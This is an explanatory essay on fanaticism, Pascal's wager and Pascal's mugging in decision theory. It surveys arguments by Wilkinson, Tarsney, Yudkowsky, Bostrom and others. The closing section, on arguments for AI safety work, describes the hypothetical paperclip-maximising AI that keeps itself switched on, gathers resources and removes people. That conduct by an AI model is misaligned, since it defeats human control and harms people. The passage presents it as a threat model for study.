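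The argument works just as well with extreme numbers. Suppose there is one person on the small island and two million on the large one, and you have a 1 in a million chance of reaching the large one. A person who could be on either island has a 1 in 2,000,001 chance of survival if you head for the small one and a 2 in 2,000,001 chance if you head for the large one, so heading for the large one doubles everybody's chance. At any probability above zero, a large enough population on the large island gives the same result.

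This is a strong argument against ignoring small probabilities, because either choice offers each person on the islands only a tiny chance of rescue. It is also an argument for fanaticism, because it favors heading for the large island even though everybody will then almost certainly die, whereas heading for the small one guarantees a survivor. An opponent can reply that the outcome for the whole group matters more than each member's chances, but that means rejecting the option that every one of two million people would ask you to take. The opponent can also reject the second step, and say that once you know a particular person is waiting on the small island, you owe that person something.

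### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's favourite argument starts from a problem in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Suppose the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. A new life then makes the world better only if it is happier than average, and the average includes everyone who has ever lived. So a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to find out how well life went for the ancient Egyptians. Philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit thought this absurd, because the couple can't change how those lives went and so shouldn't have to consider them.

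Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that people who reject fanaticism run into a similar problem. Suppose they refuse to trade a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 9% chance of saving any number, however large. (Sensible people would hold out until the probabilities were much smaller, but the reasoning is the same.) Now imagine that there is a 9% chance that some event on the banks of the Nile produced as much value as 1,000 saved lives, and that this chance is tied to the options available today in the following way:

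| | 9% chance | 1% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in ancient Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A today | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Option B today | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Egypt plus option A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Egypt plus option B | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |

If only today's outcomes count, B is clearly better, because it offers a larger prize at a higher probability. But with Egypt included, A gives a 10% chance of 1,000 and B gives a 9% chance of 1,001,000. These people refuse to trade the first for the second, so they can't rank B above A. An event thousands of years ago, which they can't change, has reversed their verdict.

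The philosopher Jeffrey Russell found a flaw in this argument. The argument relies on the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better, and Russell showed that a fanatic can't accept it either. His proof uses the St Petersburg game, which gives a 1 in 2 chance of winning 2, a 1 in 4 chance of winning 4, a 1 in 8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Every prize is finite, but each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If fanaticism is true, some game of this sort is better than any finite prize.

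Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. Ticket H lets you play the game if the coin lands heads, and ticket T lets you play if it lands tails, so the tickets are equally good. Now suppose you also get an extra copy of ticket H, whichever ticket you choose. With two copies of H, you have a 1 in 2 chance of nothing, a 1 in 4 chance of 4, a 1 in 8 chance of 8, and so on. With T and H, you play whichever way the coin lands, so you have a 1 in 2 chance of 2 and the same chances as before of 4, 8, and so on. T and H together must be better, because they give you 2 where two copies of H give you nothing. Adding the same ticket to two equally good options has made one better than the other.

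So the principle meant to prove fanaticism also refutes it. Wilkinson accepts this and concludes that the principle was too strong. Russell considered limiting it to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, but saw no reason to do so except to avoid the contradiction. Wilkinson agrees, and adds that the limited principle would still let today's decisions depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

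He proposes instead that the background must be *independent* of the options, so that learning how one turned out would give you no information about the other. Ticket H is not independent of itself, so Russell's contradiction no longer arises. The requirement also excludes the table above, because it linked events in Egypt to today's options. But Wilkinson has a replacement that doesn't need such a link.

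Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in a million chance of saving a vast number, and you are extremely unsure how much value the past contains. Take a target for the total value of the world, somewhere in the middle of the range you think possible. Saving the one life makes the difference between missing and reaching the target only if the past fell short by one life or less. If your uncertainty is spread over millions of lives, the chance of that might be only 1 in 3 million. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and the past fell short, which has a chance of about 1 in 2 million. Given the right kind of wide uncertainty and a large enough number of lives at stake, for every target the gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching it as the sure life does, and for some targets it has a better chance.

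One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Hardly anyone, even among people who reject fanaticism, thinks you should choose the dominated option. So the gamble plus the uncertain past is better than the sure life plus the uncertain past. Wilkinson's weaker principle then implies that the gamble is also better when you leave the past out, as fanaticism claims.

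Rejecting the principle has an odd consequence, which Wilkinson illustrates with the Indus Valley civilisation because archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt. Suppose you are unsure how much value that civilisation contained, and your probability distribution over the possible amounts has a particular shape. You must then prefer the gamble. But you also know that if you spent years digging up the Indus Valley and learned the exact amount, you would no longer think the gamble better, *whatever* the amount was. It seems irrational to need years of digging to change your mind when you already know what you would conclude.

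The complaint is fair, but fanatics have a very similar problem. Two separate St Petersburg games that are identical in every respect must be equally good. Yet once a fanatic learns what the first game paid, which must be a finite amount, they would prefer the second game, still unplayed. So the fanatic also knows in advance that they will change their mind whatever they learn. Wilkinson replies that the cases differ, because learning about the Indus Valley only adds the same constant to both options, while learning the result of a game replaces one option with something quite different. That difference is real and may be enough to justify his weaker principle, but the fanatic's position is still uncomfortable.

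The new argument also proves much more than fanaticism. Wilkinson acknowledges that it leads to almost every verdict of expected value theory, so anyone who accepts it must prefer a 51% chance of saving two million people to saving one million for certain. Many people who have no view about odds of 1 in 10^100 would refuse that gamble, and they may decide that the principle about ancient Egypt is less plausible than it looked.

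Kowalczyk admits that his own premises also contradict each other once infinitely many people might exist. Russell has said that repairs of this kind may be a sign of "something wrong about the underlying ideas". Kowalczyk compares the problem to an old puzzle about counting. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, because most whole numbers aren't squares. But you can pair every whole number with its own square, which suggests that there are equally many. Mathematicians kept counting finite collections despite this puzzle. Kowalczyk thinks "better" may similarly have no settled meaning in some infinite cases, but that fanaticism is true on every reasonable way of settling it.

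### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very improbable outcomes as if they couldn't happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, the French naturalist Buffon adopted it later in the century, and the philosophers Monton and Nicholas Smith have revived it.

Proposals to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold differ in how they set it. Buffon uses the same threshold for every decision, which rules out fanaticism. Smith's threshold can vary between decisions. According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a reading on which the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome, so no outcome is ignored. This resolves the St Petersburg game, which was Smith's main worry, but doesn't change the verdict on Dyson's Wager.

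Smith argues that people may ignore small probabilities because they have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision. Everyone agrees that you may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero. If a rule must allow for a small error, you may also ignore one with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning applies to the new rule. If you may ignore probabilities below ε, a small allowance for error lets you ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability.

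A fixed threshold also has practical problems. If your threshold is 1 in a million, you must ignore every possible winning number in a fair lottery with ten million tickets, even though one of them is certain to come up. Whether an event passes the threshold depends on how finely you describe it. "The bridge collapses" may be above the threshold while "the bridge collapses at 3:14 on Tuesday" is below it.

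Small risks also add up. Suppose you ignore any risk of death below 1 in 5,000, and every day you take a convenient shortcut that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing you. After thirty years, the chance that it has killed you is about two in three. You could avoid this by considering all the days together, but then you need a rule for which decisions to group, and different groupings will lead to different choices.

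Defenders of discounting small probabilities have better versions of the view. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) identifies "tail discounting" as the most promising. You rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end, perhaps the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%. The result no longer depends on how finely you describe the outcomes, and you can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so you never choose an option that is plainly dominated. But the cutoff is still sharp, so a very slight increase in a prize's probability can take it from mattering only in ties to deciding the choice.

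### Putting a ceiling on value

Many economists prefer to keep every probability and limit how much outcomes can count, which is enough to avoid fanaticism. They measure outcomes by a utility that rises as the outcome gets better but never passes an upper bound. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000). Saving one life then has a utility of about one millionth. Saving more people always has a higher utility, but it never reaches 1. A 1 in 10 million chance of saving any number of people therefore has an expected utility of less than one ten-millionth, so saving one life for certain is better.

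The problem with this formula appears when the stakes rise. It ranks a 90% chance of saving two people above saving one for sure, since the gamble scores nearly twice as much. But when the numbers of people are ten million times larger, saving ten million for certain scores 0.909, while a 90% chance of saving twenty million scores only 0.857. The preference reverses even though the probabilities and the ratio of lives saved are the same. Wilkinson thinks this makes no sense for moral value. Your hundredth apple may be worth less to you than your first, but the hundredth person you save has as much to lose as the first.

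The number of good lives in ancient Egypt matters here as well. If what matters is how good the world is as a whole, the formula has to cover all the good lives there have ever been. The more good lives the past contains, the closer the world already is to the ceiling, and the less another life adds. With the figures above, once the past contains more than about nine million good lives, a 1 in 10 million chance of a vast number of extra lives beats saving one life for certain. A theory meant to reject such gambles then accepts them because of what happened thousands of years ago. You could leave the past out and count only the difference your own choice makes, but then your preferences depend on where you start counting.

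Bounded utility still has the advantage of ruling out the St Petersburg games that cause so much trouble for fanatics, because no gamble can have infinite expected utility if no outcome can have a utility above 1. Someone who thinks those paradoxes are worse than letting choices depend on ancient history has a respectable reason to accept a bound.

### Unaffected planets and small differences

In an earlier paper, which Wilkinson discusses, Christian Tarsney requires people only to avoid options that are stochastically dominated. He argues that even this weaker requirement in many cases favors a long shot with higher expected value over a sure thing, at probabilities down to 1 in a billion and probably a good deal lower. The reason is that people are very unsure how much value there is in the rest of the universe, partly because they don't know how many planets have inhabitants. This uncertainty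 plays the role that Egypt played earlier, and it is wide enough to make the long shot stochastically dominate the sure thing.

This approach agrees with expected value maximisation about most practical choices, without committing you to follow it for probabilities as small as 1 in 10^100. As before, the drawback is that your choice depends on your uncertainty about planets you can't affect. Wilkinson also doubts that the approach avoids fanaticism. A reasonable person should give some credence to even wider uncertainty, and he thinks a little of this credence is enough to bring back the fanatical verdicts.

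In the usual examples, such as Dyson's Wager, the good outcome is almost impossible. Tarsney's later work considers acts that slightly change the probability of an outcome that is already fairly likely. In an election, for example, the candidate you support may already have a 50% chance of winning, and your vote raises it by a tiny amount. Neither winning nor losing is improbable, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would ignore neither. The volunteer with the sandbags is in the same position as the voter. Tarsney points out that if an act cuts the probability of human extinction from 50% to very slightly less, tail discounting gives it exactly the same weight as ordinary expected value maximisation does.

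Opponents of fanaticism could extend their rule to ignore small *differences* in probability as well, but Tarsney proves that this makes their preferences circular. For example, a wheel might have 1,000 equally likely slots, each of which gives you 1,001 extra days of happy life. You are offered a trade that adds one day to every slot but takes 1,001 days away from slot 1. If you ignore 1 in 1,000 differences in probability, you accept, because you gain a day in the other 999 slots. You then accept the same trade for slot 2, and so on for every slot. After 1,000 trades, each slot has gained 1,000 days and lost 1,001, so you are certain to get one day fewer than you had at the start, even though you preferred each trade to keeping what you had.

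This loss is small, and somebody who ignored only differences in probability below 1 in 10^15 would need at least 10^15 trades before losing out. Tarsney counts this in their favour but still thinks circular preferences are a serious fault.

He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead say that reason often doesn't settle these choices. Somebody facing the wheel could start with no preference about most of the trades, make them if they like, and keep track of what they have already accepted. After 999 trades they would refuse the last one, because it would leave them with something plainly worse than what they started with. This avoids both the circle and the obligation to bet on long shots. But two people with the same evidence and values could then make opposite choices about Dyson's Wager without either making a mistake. Critics who want to call the positronium donor irrational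 would have to give up that claim.

### What the charge of fanaticism proves

In *Summary*, a short guide to Wilkinson's first paper, Harris reckons that people who reject fanaticism must accept at least three unappealing features. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the best of a bad set of options. But counting the unappealing features doesn't show how bad each one is. Fanatics have to let a person die for a 1 in 10^100 chance of something wonderful. Many people will find that harder to accept than a strange dependence on ancient Egypt, and the arguments above don't show that they are wrong.

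Someone who shows that an argument needs fanaticism has therefore found a real drawback, which may be a good enough reason to look for a different argument. It isn't a refutation, because every known alternative also has problems, and careful philosophers disagree about which are worse. The critic should be ready to say which of the two hundred trades they would refuse, or why they would make them all and still prefer what they started with to what they ended up with.

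The critic must also show that the argument needs fanaticism. Harris thinks Wilkinson's paper strengthens the case for lobbying governments to cut their nuclear arsenals. Such lobbying has only a tiny chance of preventing the worst kind of war. But a person who ignores probabilities below 1 in a quadrillion could also support it, if its chance of success is 1 in a million and enough lives are at stake.

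## What does Pascal's mugger exploit, and how does it differ from the other two faults?

In Pascal's mugging, the stranger who asks for money also says how much is at stake, so he can raise the stakes just by claiming more. He profits if his victim's estimate of the odds is wrong. The donor in Dyson's Wager, by contrast, estimates the odds from physics, and nobody profits from an error.

### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

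Yudkowsky set out the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's mugging*. He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (In the film *The Matrix*, people live in a computer simulation without knowing it.)

The arrows are a way of writing very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows mean doing this repeatedly:

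3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3). This is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, in which each three is the exponent of the one below. The known universe has about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out the number's digits. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation.

These numbers are enormous but very easy to describe. That is a problem for the rule Yudkowsky applied to Pascal's God, under which each added detail roughly halves a story's probability. In the formal version, Solomonoff induction, the details are the bits of the shortest computer program that describes the story, and the result is the story's prior, its probability before any evidence comes in.

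Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, including the laws of the world outside the simulation and his reasons for wanting five dollars. Its prior probability is then about 1 in 10^301. Changing the death toll from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 might take another ten bits. That makes the story about a thousand times less probable, but it multiplies the number of deaths by a factor too large for anyone to write out. So the expected number of deaths goes up, and the mugger can always raise it further by adding another arrow.

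Most people would laugh and keep their five dollars. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI programmed to calculate this way, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, a minute probability of 3^^^^3 deaths could outweigh everything on Earth in its calculations.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up, Yudkowsky regrets not making clear that the problem doesn't need a mugger. Anyone who gives some probability to every possible story must include stories in which their smallest act affects 3^^^3 people, or 3^^^^3. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, each larger story adds more to the expected value than the last, so the sum never converges. He also regrets coining "Pascal's mugging", because people had begun to use it for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes charity appeal, however probable its claims.

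### A wallet for a thousand quadrillion days

In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal twice the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal refuses, even when the offer rises to ten times the contents. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at those odds gives an expected return of twice what Pascal hands over.

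Pascal has a good answer to this. His wallet holds 10 livres. There may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000, because he probably doesn't have that much money.

So the mugger stops talking about money. He says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal has already admitted that he maximises expected value and that 2,000 happy days are worth exactly twice as much to him as 1,000. The mugger asks him how probable it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, and only then does the mugger make his final offer:

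- **Price:** 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal.
- **Promise:** 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10^18.
- **Credence:** 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16.
- **Expected payoff:** 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days.
- **Expected gain:** 100 − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He says he has begun to doubt whether infinite values make sense, but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet. A lower credence wouldn't have helped Pascal. If he had said 1 in 10^30, the mugger could have promised 10^32 days, which gives the same expected value of 100.

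Pascal's mistake was to state his credence before the mugger named his promise. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) describes a game in which you name a number, I name a number, and I win if mine is higher. Few people would play if they had to go first. In a second game, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n. The mugging is also this game, with 1/n as Pascal's credence and m as the mugger's promise. Baumann points out that the mugger never objects when Pascal lowers his credence for the 20,000 livres.

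*Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* analyses the exchange using logic, where changing the order of "for every" and "there is" can change a sentence's meaning. For every promise, there is a credence low enough to make the deal a bad one, but no credence above zero is low enough for every promise. Pascal committed himself to a single credence before he heard the promise.

Pascal could insist on hearing the promise first. But this helps only if he has a reason to find a larger promise harder to believe, and *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* questions whether he does. He has a reason when the promise is money, since fewer people own 20,000 livres than own 100, but this is less clear when the promise is magic. It is hard to believe that anybody has such powers at all, but a man who can conjure up 10^16 happy days can presumably conjure up 10^18.

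### When the mugger must fail

Let c(N) be the victim's credence that paying will bring a payoff of N, once the mugger has promised N. Let P be the price, in the same units. The expected payoff is c(N) × N, so an expected value maximiser pays if that is greater than P. Since the mugger can promise any N he likes, the victim is safe only if

c(N) × N ≤ P for every N

Equivalently, c(N) is never above P/N. Once an offer is close to breaking even, a promise ten times larger must get at most a tenth of the credence.

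Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who has learned to give a formula instead of a number:

c(N) = 1 / (1,000,000 × (N + 1,000))

Multiplying this by N always gives less than a millionth, so any promise is worth less than a millionth of a day to him, which is under a tenth of a second. The table compares his formula with the fixed credence of Bostrom's Pascal and with a credence that falls as the square root of the promise. Each entry is the expected payoff in days, and the mugger wins whenever it is above 1.

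| Days promised (N) | Fixed credence of 1 in 10^16 | Credence of 1 / (1,000,000 × √N) | Credence of 1 / (1,000,000 × (N + 1,000)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000000000001 | 0.00003 | 0.0000005 |
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 1 | just under 0.000001 |
| 10^18 | 100 | 1,000 | just under 0.000001 |
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 10^9 | just under 0.000001 |

The person who uses the square root becomes more sceptical each time the promise grows, without limit. They still lose their wallet, because the promise grows faster than their scepticism.

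The careful Pascal keeps his wallet, but a mugger who asked for only a ten-millionth of a day could still get it from him. Hiller and Hasan's mugger gets the whole wallet by introducing his Boss, who says that if the mugger is going to promise N days, 2^N of his colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal has guessed that the chance of a promise of exactly N days is 1 in 2^N, so the number of colleagues cancels out the low probability. Each large value of N now adds almost a millionth of a day to the expected payoff, and because there are infinitely many such values, the total has no limit. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues is crazy, so he divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion, but it still has no limit.

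The Boss has raised the promise from N days to N × 2^N, but Pascal's credence still falls only about as fast as N rises. Pascal can fix this by putting 2^N into the denominator of his formula. The mugger then accuses him of choosing whichever formula lets him keep his wallet. The complaint is fair, and Pascal can answer it only with an independent reason for his credence to fall that fast.

### The leverage penalty

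The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's post on 21 October 2007, which is quoted in an encyclopedia entry also called *Pascal's mugging*. He proposed that even if very many people are in danger, their fate is unlikely to depend on what a random person claims to be able to do.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Suppose one engineer controls the water supply for a city of a million people. A resident who didn't yet know who they were should put their chance of being the engineer at about one in a million. More generally, if N people's lives depend on one person, the chance of being that person is about 1 in N. The prior then falls as fast as the stakes rise, for a reason that doesn't depend on wanting to refuse the mugger.

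But the mugger's offer can still be worth taking if the probability that he is telling the truth falls only as fast as the number of lives rises. If he offers to save N lives for five dollars and the probability is 1 in N, the deal saves one life in expectation, which is a bargain. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a customer who happily haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. Yudkowsky therefore wants to combine the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. If the story also needs 1,000 bits to describe, the offer saves about 10^-301 lives in expectation, however large N is.

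This may not protect Bostrom's Pascal, since the mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself and his decision affects nobody else. A defender could count days instead of people, because in a life of 10^18 days, very few can be the day on which the person secures all the rest.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that someone who accepts an extreme penalty can't learn from experience. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. (A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) The victim puts the probability at 1 in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes of infinite blackness and blue fire tears open the sky, but the victim still refuses. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, the victim would need to see something a googolplex times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he isn't. Nobody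 can ever see such evidence, because it will always be more probable that their neurons rearranged themselves by chance and produced the experience.

A few days later, the same victim is working at a physics institute when a colleague shows them some simple equations that explain dark energy. The equations fit all the telescope data, but they also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could then affect all those lives by surviving or failing to survive. The victim finds this too improbable to believe and concludes that the equations must be wrong. This is a ridiculous way to do physics, but it follows from the same prior that justified refusing to give the mugger five dollars.

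Yudkowsky has a partial answer. Suppose the victim thinks that a hole in the sky is at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Seeing one then raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1 in N to at least a billion in N, and multiplying by N gives at least a billion expected lives. N cancels, so the victim should pay because of the evidence. This is much more sensible, although the victim is still practically certain that paying will achieve nothing. Yudkowsky finds the reasoning suspiciously clever, and says that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been a mistake and start listening. By the end of the post he calls the problem wide open.

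The leverage penalty does little harm with smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach might one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 1 in 10^68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who writes down the results of 226 coin tosses has seen something equally improbable. Looking around an ordinary room gives you plenty of evidence that you are living on Earth early in its history. So the penalty is no reason to reject a claim of that size without looking at the evidence.

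### Other muggers

The condition for safety assumes that Pascal gets nothing by refusing. Hiller and Hasan dispute this. In their dialogue, a stranger asks Pascal how likely it is that some other visitor from the Seventh Dimension will reward him *because* he kept his wallet. Pascal can't see why this should be less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger had tricked him into considering remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. Hiller and Hasan add that a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's wanting it is evidence that he has no such powers.

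Yudkowsky doesn't believe that possibilities like these can cancel out exactly, and with stakes this high even a tiny difference matters. If paying makes 10^18 happy days more likely than refusing does by only 1 in 10^17, the expected gain is still ten days, or ten times the price. Hiller and Hasan can fairly reply that Pascal has no reason to think the difference favours paying, and that may be enough for him to refuse. But his decision then depends on a comparison that nobody can make to seventeen decimal places, much like the comparison between Pascal's God and a god who rewards sceptics.

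### Outlandish or just unlikely?

Another approach is to stop treating magic as if it were a very unlikely lottery result. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, compares two offers, both of which cost you your pocket change:

- **Mugger:** a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension.
- **Moonshot:** a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

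Patrick Kaczmarek would back away from the man and play the warlord's game, and he thinks many people feel the same way. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so an expected value maximiser must treat them alike. Ignoring small probabilities doesn't explain the different reactions either, because both payoffs are extremely improbable, and a threshold high enough to rule out the magic may also rule out the snow.

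According to Kaczmarek, the difference is how much of your picture of the world would have to change. Snow in Los Angeles would be surprising, but cold snaps happen. A spell that saves people in another dimension would mean that you were badly wrong about the laws of nature. Ten heads in a row are improbable but not at all far-fetched, because they fit what you already believe about coins.

His first version of the principle allows you to ignore an outcome that is far enough from your understanding of the world. Kaczmarek finds that this fails when you are unsure which understanding is correct. Suppose you think string theory and loop quantum gravity are equally likely to be right, and you have built a device in your garage. Switching it on will destroy the world if string theory is right and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is. Say that the destruction of the world is at a distance of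 1 on string theory and 100 on loop quantum gravity. The average distance is 50.5, which still sounds pretty outlandish, so it seems that you may switch the device on even though you think there is a 50% chance that it will kill everyone.

He also constructs a case with three possible events and three models of the world. You give 49% credence to a model that favours event 1, 49% to one that favours event 3, and 2% to one that favours event 2. Event 2 is moderately far-fetched on both of the 49% models, at a distance of 100. Events 1 and 3 are each at a distance of 1 on the model that favours them and 200 on the other two. Weighted by credence, the average distance is about 102 for events 1 and 3 and about 98 for event 2. If you may ignore any event with an average distance above 100, you may ignore events 1 and 3 and treat event 2 as certain, even though you give only 2% credence to the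 model that favours it.

Kaczmarek's revised principle avoids both results. An outcome now counts as outlandish only if it happens solely in models that you scarcely believe and that together get a tiny share of your credence. The device in the garage is no longer outlandish, because you give string theory a 50% chance. The magic spell still is, so you may treat the mugger's offer as a certain loss of your pocket change. You have to do the calculation for the snow.

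This has an advantage over an extreme leverage penalty, because if the sky did open, you would have to take models with magic in them more seriously, and the mugger's powers would soon stop being outlandish. But a fanatic would then go back to multiplying probabilities by payoffs, and a mugger with a convincing enough display could win by naming a large number. Kaczmarek also reintroduces probability, because someone has to decide how little credence makes a group of models negligible. That threshold may be as hard to justify as the probability thresholds people use for outcomes.

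Kaczmarek raises a further problem himself. Suppose someone offers you two outlandish bets that are equally unlikely to pay off, but one prize is twice as large as the other. If you may ignore outlandish outcomes but don't have to, you could ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. Requiring people to ignore all outlandish outcomes would prevent this, but Kaczmarek is inclined to let them take a chance on magic if they want to.

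His principle only stops the warlord from making up for an implausible lie with a bigger one. She could still be lying, and might dump the medicine in the sea whether or not it snows, so he doesn't promise complete protection from swindlers. The principle also assumes that large enough promises always become fantastical, which may not be true of every topic. For example, Dylan Balfour's mugger makes claims about human extinction, which don't require magic.

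Martin Smith (not the Nicholas Smith who defends ignoring small probabilities) similarly proposes that people may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and calculate expected value with the rest. The more explanation an outcome would need, the more abnormal it is. If you drive to the shops to buy painkillers for a friend and kill someone on the way, there must be an explanation, such as failed brakes. If the one marked ticket comes up in a fair draw, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to come up. On this view, you may ignore the danger of a short drive, but you may not enter an innocent person in a lottery that kills the holder of the marked ticket, however many tickets there are.

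Smith's theory deals with the mugger, since a stranger's having magic powers would need a lot of explanation. Kaczmarek thinks it would also allow people to ignore the children in Moonshot, presumably because snow in Los Angeles would need some explanation too. A more serious difficulty is that abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. Suppose a damaged roof rests on twenty supports and will fall if any of them fails. If each has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has about a one in three chance of falling. Yet any single failure would be abnormal, so a collapse is no less abnormal, and Smith's rule could let you ignore the risk and move in. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three other objections. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them and suggests ways to modify the theory.

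### How the three faults come apart

The cases below show that being a fanatic, being an easy victim, and betting on something that no evidence can test are three different faults. The first two are easy to confuse because Bostrom's Pascal has both.

| Case | Is the payoff beyond the reach of evidence? | Can someone win by naming a bigger number? | Does a tiny probability decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
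| A believer who wagers on God at even odds | Yes | No | No |
| A fanatic with steeply falling credences | No | No | Yes |
| A cautious donor who falls for a fake charity | No | Yes | No |
| A person who plays Moonshot | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's Pascal | No | Yes | Yes |

The believer thinks that nothing anyone could learn in this life bears on whether God exists, so she keeps the probability at one half. She values salvation at a large but finite amount and would stop wagering if she thought the chance was below 1 in 1,000. Strangers can't persuade her by promising miracles, because she believes them less the more they promise. You can object that she is betting on something untestable, but not that her bet depends on a remote chance.

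The fanatic would buy a ticket with a 1 in 10^100 chance of winning if the prize were large enough, she had inspected the machine that makes the draw, and she knew that the organisers could pay, and the draw would show whether she had won. When a stranger promises her something, she uses the careful Pascal's formula, so making the promise larger never persuades her to hand over her wallet. Fanaticism is a view about how to act on a given probability, and it doesn't settle how much to believe strangers. But if she gives even a 1% chance that the square-root formula is right, her overall credence will fall too slowly as the promises grow, and promises of more than 10^16 days will persuade her.

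A cautious donor who ignores every probability below 1 in a million can still make the same mistake as Bostrom's Pascal. A man tells her that giving $1,000 to his vaccine charity will save 50 lives. She thinks there is a 1% chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected benefit is half a life, and she knows of a better charity. He then says that the vaccine will save 50,000 lives. She keeps her estimate at 1%, so the expected benefit rises to 500 lives, and she writes the cheque. Her mistake is leaving the probability unchanged when he makes a much larger claim, and no sensible threshold would prevent it, because none would exclude a 1% chance. The man is a fraud, which she could have found out by calling the charity regulator.

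Anyone who plays Moonshot acts on a very small chance. If the chance of snow were 1 in 100,000 and the medicine would save two million children, the offer would be worth 20 expected lives, provided the warlord keeps her word. The player will find out in a week whether it has snowed. Anybody can check how many children need the medicine, so the warlord can't improve the deal by inventing more of them. The player need not be a fanatic either, since she might refuse every bet with less than a 1 in a billion chance of success.

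Bostrom's Pascal has two of the faults but not the third. The mugger promises to perform the magic tomorrow, so Pascal will soon know whether it worked. Pascal could also have asked for one free happy day as a demonstration before he handed over his wallet.

### A question for each charge

A critic who calls an argument Pascalian can be asked to say which of these questions it fails:

- **Pascal's wager:** What could anyone find out before acting that would change the decision? If the answer is nothing, the argument has the wager's fault, even if the probability is one half.
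- **Pascal's mugging:** If somebody made the claimed stakes a thousand times larger without offering any new evidence, would the case for paying get stronger? If it would, the person making the claim can charge whatever they like.
- **Fanaticism:** Does the conclusion survive if we leave out every probability that the critic considers too small to count? The critic has to name a number, and has to say whether it applies to the baseline risk or to the difference made.

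## What arguments are actually given for AI safety work?

The arguments for AI safety work depend on very different numbers, but they all assume that an advanced AI system could do catastrophic harm even if nobody wanted it to.

### Why anyone expects AI to be dangerous

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the usual reasoning for this. Two critics, Müller and Cannon, had boiled it down to two premises and a conclusion:

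1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

The stock example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is clever enough, it turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people. Staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to get people out of the way even if it didn't hate them.

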